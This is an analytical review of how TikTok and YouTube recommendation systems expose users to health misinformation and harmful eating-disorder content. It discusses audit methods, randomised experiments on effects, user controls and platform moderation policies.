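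The same team examined 250 top posts under recovery hashtags and found that half contained material that reinforced eating disorders, such as calorie counts or before-and-after pictures. Shared hashtags and audiences may explain why feeds show recovery videos alongside videos that reinforce eating disorders. They may also explain why the pro-vaccine test accounts got anti-vaccine videos.

Young people describe something similar. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, interviewed 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experienced disordered eating. Some described watching a single recovery video and then getting a run of harmful ones. The correlation comes from monthly totals, so it can't confirm which kind of video came first. Griffiths and colleagues did not analyse the order, though the donated files contain the start times they would need.

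#### Does engagement bring more of the same?

In *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024) asked 230 Australian students, 78% of them women, about their TikTok use and any symptoms of eating disorders. The students looked up their last 20 recommended videos and reported which were about appearance or eating (Dolan, 2024, *Can TikTok exacerbate eating disorders?*). They also reported which ones they had liked, shared or commented on.

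Students who engaged more with such videos were recommended more of them. Students who were recommended more of them compared their looks with other people's more often, and those who made these comparisons more often had more symptoms. Total screen time was not associated with symptoms. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain write in their review that engagement "predicted increased algorithmic recommendation", but the students in the study reported both at one time, from the same 20 videos. If every student likes one in five of the appearance videos they are shown, a student shown ten will like two and a student shown five will like one. The number of likes would then rise with the number of recommendations even if likes had no effect on what was recommended. The result is consistent with a feedback loop, but test accounts provide much better evidence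 that one exists.

Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues (2026), in *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, reviewed 58 studies of TikTok, eating disorders and body image, and singled out the 2024 research by Griffiths and colleagues for its use of people's own data. They suggest collecting records from people who have just joined TikTok, to see how the feed changes as the app gathers information about them. That would help show whether changes in the feed come before or after users' worries about eating or their bodies, though new users may already have those worries when they join.

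### Would they have watched it anyway?

The algorithm's influence is also hard to separate from users' choices in political videos. In one set of viewing data, men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump. NYU Tandon's *What's in your TikTok feed?* quotes Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, asking how much of this the algorithms drove and how much came from "the content that people want".

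The question is older than short-video feeds. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. A simple count credits the recommender system with the visit to the hat's page, even though the shopper may also need a hat and might have searched for one anyway. Such counts had attributed roughly 10% to 30% of website activity to recommendations, but the paper argues that the true effect could be much smaller.

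A man planning to look up testosterone boosters one evening might first see a false video about them in his feed. Without the feed, he might have watched something equally false. To measure how much the feed added to his exposure to misinformation, researchers need to know what he would have watched otherwise, and no viewing record contains that.

### Bots that copy a real person

Homa Hosseinmardi and her colleagues approximated the missing comparison on YouTube by combining real users' viewing histories with test accounts. Their study, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), later published in *PNAS*, examined highly partisan political videos.

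The method works as follows:

1. The researchers take a real person's YouTube history, from data collected by the audience-measurement company Nielsen.
2. Several bots watch the first part of that history in order, giving each video half the time the person gave it. YouTube should now infer similar tastes for all of them.
3. The bots then split up. One continues with the videos the person really watched next, however the person reached them. The others, the counterfactual bots, watch only what YouTube recommends and choose by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next suggested video.
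4. The researchers compare how partisan the two sets of videos are.

Suppose 20 of the real person's next 50 videos are highly partisan. If a counterfactual bot gets 12, recommendations alone would have supplied 12 and the person's own choices added 8. If the bot gets 28, the recommendations were more partisan than what the person chose to watch.

On average, bots that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users did, and the gap was widest for the users who watched the most of it. In another test, after bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly. The team concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its system in 2019, what people watched mostly reflected their own preferences.

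This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the bots share a history and differ only in who chooses the next video. But the comparison begins after the person has already been using YouTube. If earlier recommendations had led her to like partisan videos, both bots would inherit that influence, and the method would count it as her own preference. The method measures what her choices add after the split, but can't show where her preferences came from.

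The choice of baseline also matters in the Kempelen Institute's YouTube audit. After accounts had watched only false vaccine videos, such videos rose to 13% of their recommendations. That share is much larger than a new account's, but well below the 100% the accounts had been watching. A viewer who then followed the recommendations would have watched far fewer false vaccine videos than before.

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) tested several recommendation methods on stored data. It counted the recommended items that carried content warnings, such as for blood and gore, and used each person's own history as the baseline. Personalised methods amplified such items less than lists of popular items or random picks did, and one recommended fewer of them than the users' histories contained. The tests did not involve short video, and nobody reacted to the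 recommendations, so they leave out any feedback loop.

### The amplification paradox

Audits have found that bots which blindly follow recommendations are shown increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Yet studies of real viewing suggest that most people reach extreme content by routes other than recommendations, such as links from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both findings can be true.

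The simulated users value some items more than others and choose from the system's recommendations, which are items that similar users consumed. Extreme content is niche, meaning a few people value it highly and most get little from it.

In a hypothetical example, ten suggestions appear beside a video about tiredness, and one promotes a parasite cleanse. A bot that clicks at random picks the cleanse a tenth of the time. When it does, its next list may contain three cleanse videos, because the few people who watch them tend to watch a lot of them. An ordinary tired person picks the cleanse perhaps one time in a hundred. She usually picks a video about sleep, and the system then offers her fewer cleanse videos, so she rarely reaches the lists that the bot can reach.

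The simulation shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for what happens on any real platform. It also mainly concerns people who don't want the niche content. By the same logic, someone who values parasite cleanses will click on videos about them and be offered more. The opioid-myth audit found a similar pattern on YouTube, where recommendations led away from myths on average, but a viewer already watching a myth video could often find another.

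The argument depends on false content being niche. That is plausible for flat-earth claims but much less so for wellness claims, since poorly supported claims were both common and popular in the TikTok gut-health sample. If ordinary viewers enjoy false claims about bloating as much as true ones, their choices won't lead the system to recommend fewer false ones.

### A feed with no list to choose from

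Both studies involve users who pick from a set of options. In TikTok's For You feed, the next video starts automatically, and the user can reject it only after it has begun. A claim such as "sunscreen causes cancer" takes about a second to read, so the user may already have seen it by then. A bot that clicks on whatever YouTube suggests is a poor imitation of a person, but everyone on TikTok sees at least the opening of whatever the system chooses. A bot that accepts every recommendation is therefore fairly realistic in a short-video feed when measuring exposure alone.

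Routes other than recommendation also matter less on TikTok than on YouTube. A YouTube viewer can reach a video promoting a false cure through a subscription, a search or a link on someone's blog, and the real users in the counterfactual study used these routes. In both sets of donated TikTok records, about nine in ten views were of videos from accounts the person did not follow. Some of those views came from searches, but the recommendation system probably chose most of the videos.

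On the other hand, the feed gives the system more evidence of what people dislike. When someone picks one of ten suggestions on YouTube, her choice reveals little about the other nine, which she may not have noticed. In the feed, she reacts to every video. If she swipes past each video about parasite cleanses within a second, the system could stop showing them sooner than YouTube would.

A feed that learns from a user's reactions gives her what she wants only if those reactions match her wishes. Clicking on a title takes some intention, but people can linger on a video without meaning to, even when it appals them. The finding that people's viewing mostly reflects their preferences may therefore apply to short-video feeds in a weaker form, in which the feed reflects what holds people's attention. For many users and subjects, that is close to what they prefer, but the difference may be large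 for someone with an eating disorder or a new diagnosis.

Repeating the counterfactual study on TikTok would be difficult. A YouTube bot can open every video in a person's history, but TikTok's For You feed adjusts to a user's reactions to the videos it has offered, and researchers can't make it offer the same ones again. After the split, the bot standing in for the person would also need to predict how she would react to videos she never saw. Software trained to imitate real users still predicts their viewing times poorly.

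The mental health audit contains a rough substitute. Mental health videos made up more than twice as large a share of the feed for accounts that lingered on the subject as for passive accounts. That difference can't be attributed to the viewer alone, or split by percentage between the viewer and the system, because it required both the lingering and a system that responds to watch time.

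## Whether exposure changes beliefs and health behaviour

A woman whose feed shows her a video claiming that sunscreen causes cancer might swipe it away, watch it without believing it, or believe it and keep using sunscreen because she burns easily. The video changes her risk of skin cancer only if it leads her to use less sunscreen.

Researchers can't tell from viewing records how often a false video about sunscreen changes what viewers do, because people who already distrust sunscreen are more likely to watch such videos. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to watch either the false video or something else. The groups should then be alike on average, so a clear difference between them afterwards is probably due to the videos. The meaning of that difference depends on what the comparison group watched and what the researchers measured.

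### Body image after eight minutes of videos

In *#ForYou?*, Blackburn and Hogg (2024) randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28, most of them in Australia, to watch one of two seven-to-eight-minute TikTok compilations. One showed young women starving themselves, joking about it and giving tips such as eating ice cubes to curb hunger. It also included about a minute of workout and juice-cleanse clips. The other compilation showed nature, animals, cooking and comedy.

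The women rated their satisfaction with their appearance on a nine-point scale before and after. It fell by 0.44 points in the group that watched pro-eating-disorder videos and by 0.17 in the other group, so those videos accounted for an extra fall of 0.27 points. That is about 0.16 standard deviations of the women's initial ratings, enough to move a woman from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. Acceptance of society's beauty ideals rose in the first group relative to the second by a similarly small amount.

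Participants answered immediately after watching the videos, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted even a few hours. Of the 838 people who agreed to take part, 555 didn't finish. Most of them quit before the videos, during questions about their bodies or eating. This probably did little to bias the comparison, but it may have removed the women most troubled by the subject.

Blackburn and Hogg also describe an experiment by Pryde and Prichard in which fitness videos on TikTok worsened young women's mood but did not make them less satisfied with their bodies. They also cite older research in which people with diagnosed eating disorders reported worse symptoms after ten minutes of pro-anorexia content on Tumblr. An average effect in mostly healthy women may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on patients, who are also shown far more of these videos. These experiments tested harmful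 content in general rather than misinformation specifically. Dubious claims, such as juices that "get rid of belly fat", made up a small part of the compilation.

### What people learn from ADHD videos

Schiros, Bowman and Antshel (2025), in *Misinformation mayhem*, tested the effect of false content more directly by having one presenter record accurate and false videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They recruited 490 students at Syracuse University who had never had an ADHD diagnosis but reported at least two frequent symptoms. Each student watched about 12 minutes of false ADHD videos, accurate ADHD videos or videos about sleep. Before and after watching, the students answered 14 true-or-false questions about ADHD and rated their certainty in each answer from 1 to 4.

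| Videos watched | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Total certainty before | Total certainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, about ADHD | 10.0 | 8.7 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| Accurate, about ADHD | 10.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| About sleep | 10.0 | 9.8 | 33.2 | 35.2 |

The students who watched false videos got more answers wrong than before, yet they became nearly as certain as those who watched accurate ones. After the videos, all the students also answered 20 questions about six descriptions of possible patients. The false-video group scored 1.4 points lower than the accurate-video group, or about 0.7 standard deviations. This effect is much larger than the one on body image, but it is also easier to produce, since the test covered the subject of the videos the students had just watched.

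Students in the false-video group were also more inclined than those in the sleep group to seek both proven treatments, such as stimulant medication (by about 0.4 standard deviations), and unproven ones, such as changes in diet (by about 0.3). But the false-video group did not differ significantly from the accurate-video group on either measure, so hearing about ADHD for 12 minutes may have mattered more than the false claims.

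Schiros and colleagues worry that such videos will send people who don't need treatment to overstretched clinics. That could happen, but these students had an average symptom score similar to that of young adults diagnosed with ADHD. For some of them, asking for an assessment would be sensible, even if a bad video prompted it.

The experiment also offers some evidence on whether false videos hold attention better, which can't be determined from like counts. The students rated the false videos as more entertaining than the accurate ones (20.2 against 17.5 out of 35) and as more expert. However, the researchers wrote both sets of scripts, and the students couldn't swipe away, so watch times can't be compared.

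In *A double-edged hashtag*, Karasavva, Miller and colleagues (2025) showed 843 Canadian students the same ten popular TikTok videos about ADHD, the five that psychologists had rated highest and the five they had rated lowest. The study had no comparison group. About half the students then chose to watch a psychologist critique the videos. Among these, students who had said they didn't have ADHD became less sure that they didn't after watching the TikToks. Their confidence fell from 5.15 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 5.06 after the critique. Those who had diagnosed themselves became slightly surer that they had ADHD, and the critique didn't reverse this.

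Everyone saw both good and bad videos, so these shifts can't be attributed to the false claims. The students also estimated on average that 34% of the population could be diagnosed with ADHD, although the condition affects roughly 3% to 7% of adults. Those who watched more ADHD videos in daily life gave higher estimates, but people who already think ADHD is common may simply be more interested in watching videos about it.

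### Vaccines, cancer and contraception

van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, describe a randomised trial in which people in the UK and the US saw five social media posts with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Among those who had said they would "definitely" get vaccinated, the share still saying so fell by 6 percentage points relative to a control group, according to *Social Media Perspectives on a Future HIV Vaccine*. Some of them may only have moved from "definitely" to "probably".

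For cancer, Varet, Fournier and Delouvée (2024), in *Assessing the role of conspiracy beliefs in oncological treatment decisions*, asked people without cancer to imagine that a doctor had recommended chemotherapy. In an experiment with 258 participants, those exposed to material supporting a conspiracy theory about cancer treatment were less willing to have chemotherapy and more willing to use unconventional medicines than those exposed to material opposing it. The opposing material could have caused part of that gap by making chemotherapy more attractive. Imagining a diagnosis is also very different from having one. *Fear and Medical Misinformation Regarding Risk of Progression or Recurrence* calls the effect of cancer misinformation on behaviour such as keeping to treatment "poorly understood".

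The evidence on contraception is weaker because it comes from a survey. *Social Media Misinformation, Contraceptive Literacy, and Psychological Well-Being Among Romanian Adolescents* links greater exposure to contraceptive misinformation with more anxiety, poorer knowledge and more fear of infertility. Anxious people may look up more alarming videos, and people who know less may be worse at rejecting what the videos claim.

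In *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025) randomly assigned 470 German-speaking adults to watch either unrelated footage or four minutes of a YouTube influencer claiming that medical science is based on lies. The two groups' attitudes to science barely differed afterwards. In an exploratory analysis, those who saw the influencer trusted scientists slightly more but were less interested in research. Most participants already thought highly of science, so they may have reacted against him. The team designed the trial to detect small to medium effects, so it could easily have missed one as small as the effect on body image.

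The research that van der Linden and colleagues reviewed suggests that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. Few studies measured behaviour.

### Small effects and large audiences

A small effect can matter if enough people see the video. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this reasoning to Facebook in a 2024 paper in *Science*, described in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of that effect was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful, whether or not the headline was true.

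The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links from the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with the link's views. In simplified form:

average effect per user = (views ÷ users) × effect per view

CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that links flagged as misinformation by fact-checkers got 8.7 million views among about 233 million US users, or 0.037 views per user. Seeing false claims lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying views per user by this effect gives an average drop of 0.056 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05.

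Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much as flagged links did. The most-viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. With 54.9 million views, it would have had as much effect as all the flagged links combined if each view lowered intentions by 0.24 points, about a sixth of the effect of a false claim. The article stated that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scroll past a headline never open the article.

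These totals assume that a person's fifth alarming headline has the same effect as the first, and that a headline glimpsed while scrolling has as much effect as one that a survey asks people to read. The outcome is intention to get vaccinated, so the researchers' estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated is much less certain than the view counts. The estimates are also for links shared on Facebook, and the ratio of 46 may be very different for TikTok videos.

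#### What this means for counting false claims

Suppose a feed of 1,000 videos contains 5 with false vaccine claims and 60 that are true but misleading. Each false video lowers a viewer's intention to vaccinate by 1.5 points, and each misleading one lowers it by 0.5. If the effects simply add up, the false videos lower intention by 7.5 points and the misleading ones by 30. An audit that counted only false claims would report an exposure rate of 0.5% and miss four-fifths of the effect. Halving the number of false videos would reduce the total effect by only a tenth.

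Whether the *Tribune* story counts as misinformation depends on the definition. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes an article of this kind as factual, but van der Linden and colleagues cite the *Tribune* headline as misinformation because it implied a cause that nobody had established. The Facebook result is therefore mainly a warning about audits that use a narrow definition, such as counting only claims a fact-checker has rated false.

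Accurate reports of rare side effects can also lower vaccination intentions, and people are entitled to know about these risks. Auditors could therefore record separately whether a video is false, whether it misleads, and whether it discourages a recommended treatment. Pecher and colleagues' count of anti-vaccine videos is a reasonable guide to the last of these.

### Seeing a claim more than once

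People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when it contradicts something they know. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. According to van der Linden and colleagues, it appears across age groups and outside the laboratory, for example with text messages, and belief rises most during the first few exposures.

A For You feed can easily produce this effect by showing someone the same claim in videos by different creators. But if the first few exposures matter most, total views are a misleading measure of a claim's influence. If each repetition added half as much belief as the one before, ten viewings by one person would have about twice the effect of a single viewing, while one viewing by each of ten people would have ten times the effect. A claim that many people see a few times could therefore do more harm overall than one that a few people see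 many times, though those few might be the most likely to act on it.

None of the experiments on ADHD, body image or distrust of science spread the videos over weeks. Researchers could do this by randomly varying how many false videos appear in volunteers' feeds for a month, but they would need a platform's help or a realistic imitation of its app. They would also have to justify showing people false medical advice for that long, which is much harder than justifying a 12-minute session followed by a corrective debriefing.

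### Reasons to expect less harm, and some benefit

The ADHD and body-image experiments ended the same day as the viewing, so they don't show how long the effects of a single viewing last. People often assume that these effects fade quickly, which is plausible given how many other videos a person sees in a week.

Experiments may also overstate the effect of a feed. The students watched 12 minutes of ADHD videos in a row, while people scrolling through TikTok abandon many videos early. But experiments could also understate the effect, because feeds don't show videos to people at random. If a feed shows false cancer cures mainly to people who are frightened of chemotherapy, the average effect on healthy volunteers could be smaller than the effect on those people.

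The best evidence on real behaviour comes from outside short-video feeds. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in Italy that used changes in media coverage to show that reports of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunisation. Another study, covering 166 countries, found only an association: a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation on social media was associated with a fall of 2 percentage points in vaccination rates. The Italian research is more convincing evidence that a false health claim can change what parents do, but it studied heavy news coverage, which is very different from a few scattered videos.

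Health content on social media can also improve knowledge. The students who watched accurate ADHD videos raised their average score on a 20-question test by half a question, although they didn't score significantly higher than those who had watched videos about sleep. *Social Media Potential and Impact on Changing Behaviors and Actions*, a review of skin-health campaigns, describes one that taught young adults about sun exposure and melanoma. Knowledge scores rose by 1.82 points with Facebook posts and by 3.04 with printed flyers.

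Some benefits have little to do with accuracy. Karasavva and colleagues suggest that ADHD videos may help people who are isolated, ashamed of their symptoms or unable to afford a professional, but say that researchers still need to document this. Schiros and colleagues measured stigma and found no significant difference among students who had watched false, accurate or unrelated videos. However, their participants had no ADHD diagnosis, so the experiment couldn't test whether people with ADHD feel less alone after hearing others describe the same problems.

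## User controls and ranking changes that have been tested

Someone who wants fewer dubious health videos can skip them, tell the app they aren't interested, filter out certain words or reset the feed. The company that runs the app has stronger options, such as removing a video, ranking it lower or changing the ranking criteria. Researchers have tested a few of these measures carefully, but mostly on other topics, such as cooking and politics.

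### Skipping and "Not interested"

Kaplan and colleagues tested user controls in TikTok's mobile app, which avoids the missing likes and follows that Mosnar and colleagues found with the website.

The team gave a test account an interest in one topic, copied its viewing history to several new accounts, and then used the copies differently. Since the copies started with the same history, any later difference between their feeds should come from how the team used them or from chance. To check the method, the team made four copies of one account, and the copies' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's.

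The topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting. None of them was misinformation, although some fitness videos give health advice. Each original account watched 25 search results on its topic and then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and sports betting made up 1.5% each.

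The team then compared three habits, using two copies of a cooking account for each. Every copy scrolled through another 200 videos.

| What the copies did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the number of cooking videos, and the button cut it by more than four-fifths, to about the level of an account with no known interests. Even the copies that kept watching got fewer cooking videos than the original had, possibly because the copied history left out the 25 search results.

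The accounts watched each cooking video before marking it, which sent the system a mixed signal. A person who pressed the button straight away might get a stronger effect. But few people would mark every video on a subject, as these accounts did, and the button is easy to miss because it appears only after a long press or in the Share menu.

### Whether the change lasts

The team ran a longer version of the experiment five times for each topic, 15 runs in all. In each run, two copies skipped the topic and two marked it "Not interested" for 200 videos. Then one copy from each pair went back to watching the topic while the other kept rejecting it. If the copy that went back got significantly more videos on the topic over the next 200, the researchers called it a relapse.

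| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With only five runs per topic, the differences between topics could easily be due to chance. The test for a relapse was also strict. If the account that kept rejecting the topic got 10 videos about it, its twin had to get at least 25 to count as having relapsed, so a noticeable rise could go uncounted.

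"Relapse" may overstate the problem. These accounts had started watching the topic again, and a feed that never responded to that would not serve someone who had changed their mind. But the system can't distinguish a change of mind from a weak moment. If a person recovering from an eating disorder marks every dieting video as unwanted for a week, then watches a few late one night, the feed may give more weight to those few views than to all the earlier marks.

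The button may protect against relapse partly because it leaves fewer videos on the topic in the feed, so the account has fewer chances to show interest again. At the rates in the cooking test, an account that had skipped cooking videos would get about 32 of them in its next 200 videos, compared with 9 or 10 for an account that had used the button.

In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, Kaplan advises people to use the "Not Interested" button because it generally works better than swiping, but not to be surprised if the videos come back. TikTok had not responded to questions by the time the article was published.

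### Using the button against false claims

Rejecting false health videos is harder than rejecting a whole topic such as cooking, because the person usually wants to keep the accurate health videos. Suppose a woman with stomach trouble is shown 20 videos about gut health, four of which make false claims. She marks those four "Not interested" and watches the other 16. The system now has 16 signs that she is interested in gut health and four that she isn't, so it will probably show her more videos about it. It can selectively cut the false ones only if they share something besides the topic, such as a creator, a hashtag or an audience. If she marked every gut-health video "Not interested", she would lose the good advice too.

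The user also has to recognise the false claims. *Abortion Misinformation on TikTok* (2023) describes a small study in which participants saw a video promoting a herbal blend for ending a pregnancy. Of the 13 who believed that people spread misinformation on TikTok deliberately, only two identified the video as misinformation. Six said they would scroll past it, five said they would check the claim, and none said they would block or report it. Scrolling past a video gives the system some information, but in the cooking test it was a much weaker signal than the button.

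Users can also try to change their feed by watching different videos. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) cites an audit in which test accounts got fewer conspiracy videos after watching many that debunked them, and another in which accounts balanced a politically skewed feed by watching mostly videos from the other side. This takes far longer than pressing a button. On TikTok it could also backfire, since the accounts interested in pro-vaccine videos were shown anti-vaccine ones too.

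*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudges to followers of misinformation accounts did not change whom they followed. Even if such nudges worked, they would have a limited effect on TikTok, where only about a tenth of the views in records donated by users were of videos from accounts they followed.

### Filters, resets and explanations

TikTok also lets users refresh the For You feed, filter out keywords and use sliders to ask for more or less of a broad subject. Kaplan and colleagues mention the first two but did not test them.

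A refresh should return the feed to something like a new account's. Baumann and colleagues' baseline accounts suggest that a fitness enthusiast would then see about 3 fitness videos in 200, down from 76. But the feed would adapt again to whatever the person watched next, which usually took fewer than 200 videos for the study's new accounts. Someone who refreshes the feed and keeps the same viewing habits might therefore get only a short break from harmful videos, and would lose the harmless parts of the old feed as well.

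A keyword filter hides videos that have a chosen word in the caption or hashtags. It suits a person who wants to see nothing about calories, but it can't separate false health claims from accurate ones. A filter on "sunscreen" would hide a dermatologist's advice along with a video claiming that sunscreen causes cancer. It would also miss that claim if someone made it aloud in a video captioned "my summer routine". A slider can reduce health videos in general, but it can't pick out the false ones either.

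Knowing why a video appeared would help users choose among these tools, but TikTok's explanations are unreliable. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared the explanations with what its test accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation. A user who stopped commenting because of such an explanation would be changing a behavior that had not influenced the recommendation.

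Kaplan and colleagues cite research showing that controls like these are often hard to find or ineffective, and that few people use them. The people most exposed to false health claims may use them least, because someone who finds a false cure convincing has no reason to ask for fewer videos about it.

### What the platforms' rules say

Companies can act without waiting for the viewer to notice anything. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) sets out rules that sort health misinformation by how much harm it could do:

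- TikTok removes false claims that could cause significant harm, such as promoting unproven treatments that may be fatal or discouraging professional care for a life-threatening condition.
- It keeps claims that could cause moderate harm out of the For You feed. The example is a false claim about treating the common cold.
- It allows people to describe their own medical experiences, as long as they don't promote misinformation or discourage professional care.

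The feed rule also covers videos that fact-checkers are still reviewing, and those that cite scientific data selectively to support a conclusion the study didn't reach. These rules took effect in September 2025. TikTok announced a new version for 24 September 2026, according to toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026), so the wording may have changed. TikTok's separate advertising rules ban promoting unproven substances or practices as medical treatments.

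TikTok's feed rule is broad. If false cold remedies are ineligible, most parasite cleanses and many claims about hormones should be too, but it is unclear how many of these videos TikTok finds. TikTok says that more than 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 was removed before anyone viewed it. That figure covers every kind of violation, and automated removal is mostly for clear-cut cases such as nudity. Misinformation usually needs review by a specialist moderator, sometimes with help from a fact-checker. TikTok also sends some videos for review once they have a high number of views, by which time the feed may have shown them to many people.

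YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*, which also covers Shorts, bans content only if it poses "a serious risk of egregious harm" by contradicting local health authorities on prevention or treatment. Its examples include claims that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, that juicing works better than chemotherapy, and that apricot seeds treat cancer. YouTube has retired its separate COVID-19 rules, but its general rules on approved vaccines still apply. It may make exceptions for people describing their own experience with a vaccine, unless they show a pattern of promoting misinformation. A first violation usually results in a warning.

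YouTube judges claims against official guidance and says its policies can change when that guidance does. Its moderators therefore don't have to settle medical disputes, but if the guidance departs from the evidence, YouTube's rules may too.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has changed its rules more. *Platforms' Policies on Health Misinformation* (Sessa, 2023) compared five platforms and found that health was among the areas where companies had developed their misinformation rules furthest, largely because of the pandemic. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It had demoted posts that fact-checkers rated false, but it said that a note would carry no such penalty. It still had a rule at the time against false health claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. The switch to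 notes therefore removed one of the main triggers for demoting milder false claims on Reels in the United States.

### Demotion and its mistakes

Demotion can go as far as barring a video from the feed. It appeals to companies because it reduces a video's audience but leaves the video up for anyone who looks for it. The clearest published result comes from Kuaishou, which reported that it cut exposure to content farms without losing watch time. No outside researcher has confirmed this result.

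Demotion is hard to detect from outside the platform. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recorded the reach of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour and compared the two sides of three contested topics. It found no evidence that TikTok was suppressing either side's reach to a moderate or large degree. The same method could help explain part of the apparent suppression of vaccine videos, but comparing two sides can't reveal a rule that reduces the reach of both.

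The main drawback of demotion is likely to be that it also affects videos flagged by mistake. In the earlier labelling example, a classifier flagged 180 of the 200 false videos in a set of 10,000, along with 490 others. Suppose that every video would otherwise get 1,000 views, and that demotion halves the views of each flagged one. The false share of all views would fall from 2% to about 1.1%, but the wrongly flagged videos would lose 245,000 views, almost three times the 90,000 lost by false videos.

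Some kinds of video will also be wrongly flagged more often than others. A doctor who rebuts a false claim has to repeat it, and a classifier may react to the repetition. Exempting educational content doesn't prevent this if the system can't recognise such content. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how TikTok removed a video in which one of the charity's staff explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok classed the video as violent and criminal behaviour and rejected the charity's appeal. One case doesn't show how common such errors are, but it shows that appeals don't always correct them.

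Patients can lose out even when moderators apply the rules correctly. Tubefilter's *TikTok is cleaning up the For You Page* (2024) listed dieting, extreme fitness, sadness (including statements of hopelessness) and overgeneralised mental health information among the subjects that TikTok was restricting in the feed. There are good reasons not to show a depressed teenager one such video after another, but a man who films himself on a bad day of depression may be looking for others who feel the same. Most views come from people who don't follow the creator, so keeping his video out of the feed hides it from most of the people who might have found him.

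People who want to avoid demotion also change their vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues note that new hashtags, euphemisms and codes keep appearing.

Another approach is to judge accounts rather than individual claims. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reports that TikTok planned to test a system for detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about medicine, politics and financial advice. An account that posts dozens of videos of AI-generated doctors a day may be identifiable from its posting pattern, without anyone checking the claims in each video. The method would miss a sincere person who posts one false video a week, and it could flag a clinic that uses AI presenters to give accurate advice.

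### Promoting recognised health sources

A company can also raise the ranking of sources it trusts. In the kidney-stone example, the urologist's accurate video scored 3.3 and the false cure scored 4.5. Multiplying the urologist's score by 1.4 would raise it to 4.6 and put it first. Nobody would have to identify the other video as false, so promotion can work against false claims that moderators haven't seen yet.

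Several experiments suggest that accurate information helps once people see it. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026), a study of frightening food videos on TikTok, cites research in which corrections from experts, or in related content shown alongside a false claim, reduced health misperceptions. In Karasavva and colleagues' ADHD study, however, a psychologist's critique didn't sway students who had diagnosed themselves, the group a correction would most need to reach.

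These studies showed people the correction, but viewers of a feed can swipe it away. A health agency video that loses most of its audience in three seconds will need a large boost to stay in the ranking. Each boost loses the company some watch time and may annoy people who came for entertainment.

The platform must also decide whom to trust. A medical licence is easy to verify but is an imperfect guide to accuracy. If TikTok boosted every licensed doctor, it would also boost the weakly supported videos by health professionals that Kang and colleagues found. Videos by a patient with a rare disease who knows the research well but has no formal qualification would move further down the feed.

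### Labels, share prompts and notes

Labels add a warning or a link to better information without changing a video's place in the feed. Platforms can easily misapply them, as TikTok did during the pandemic. *Learn the Facts About COVID-19* (2022) examined 222 TikTok videos and judged that TikTok had wrongly labelled 83 of them (37.3%) and wrongly left the label off another 17 (7.7%). One of the labelled videos came from the World Health Organization and explained that young people could catch COVID-19.

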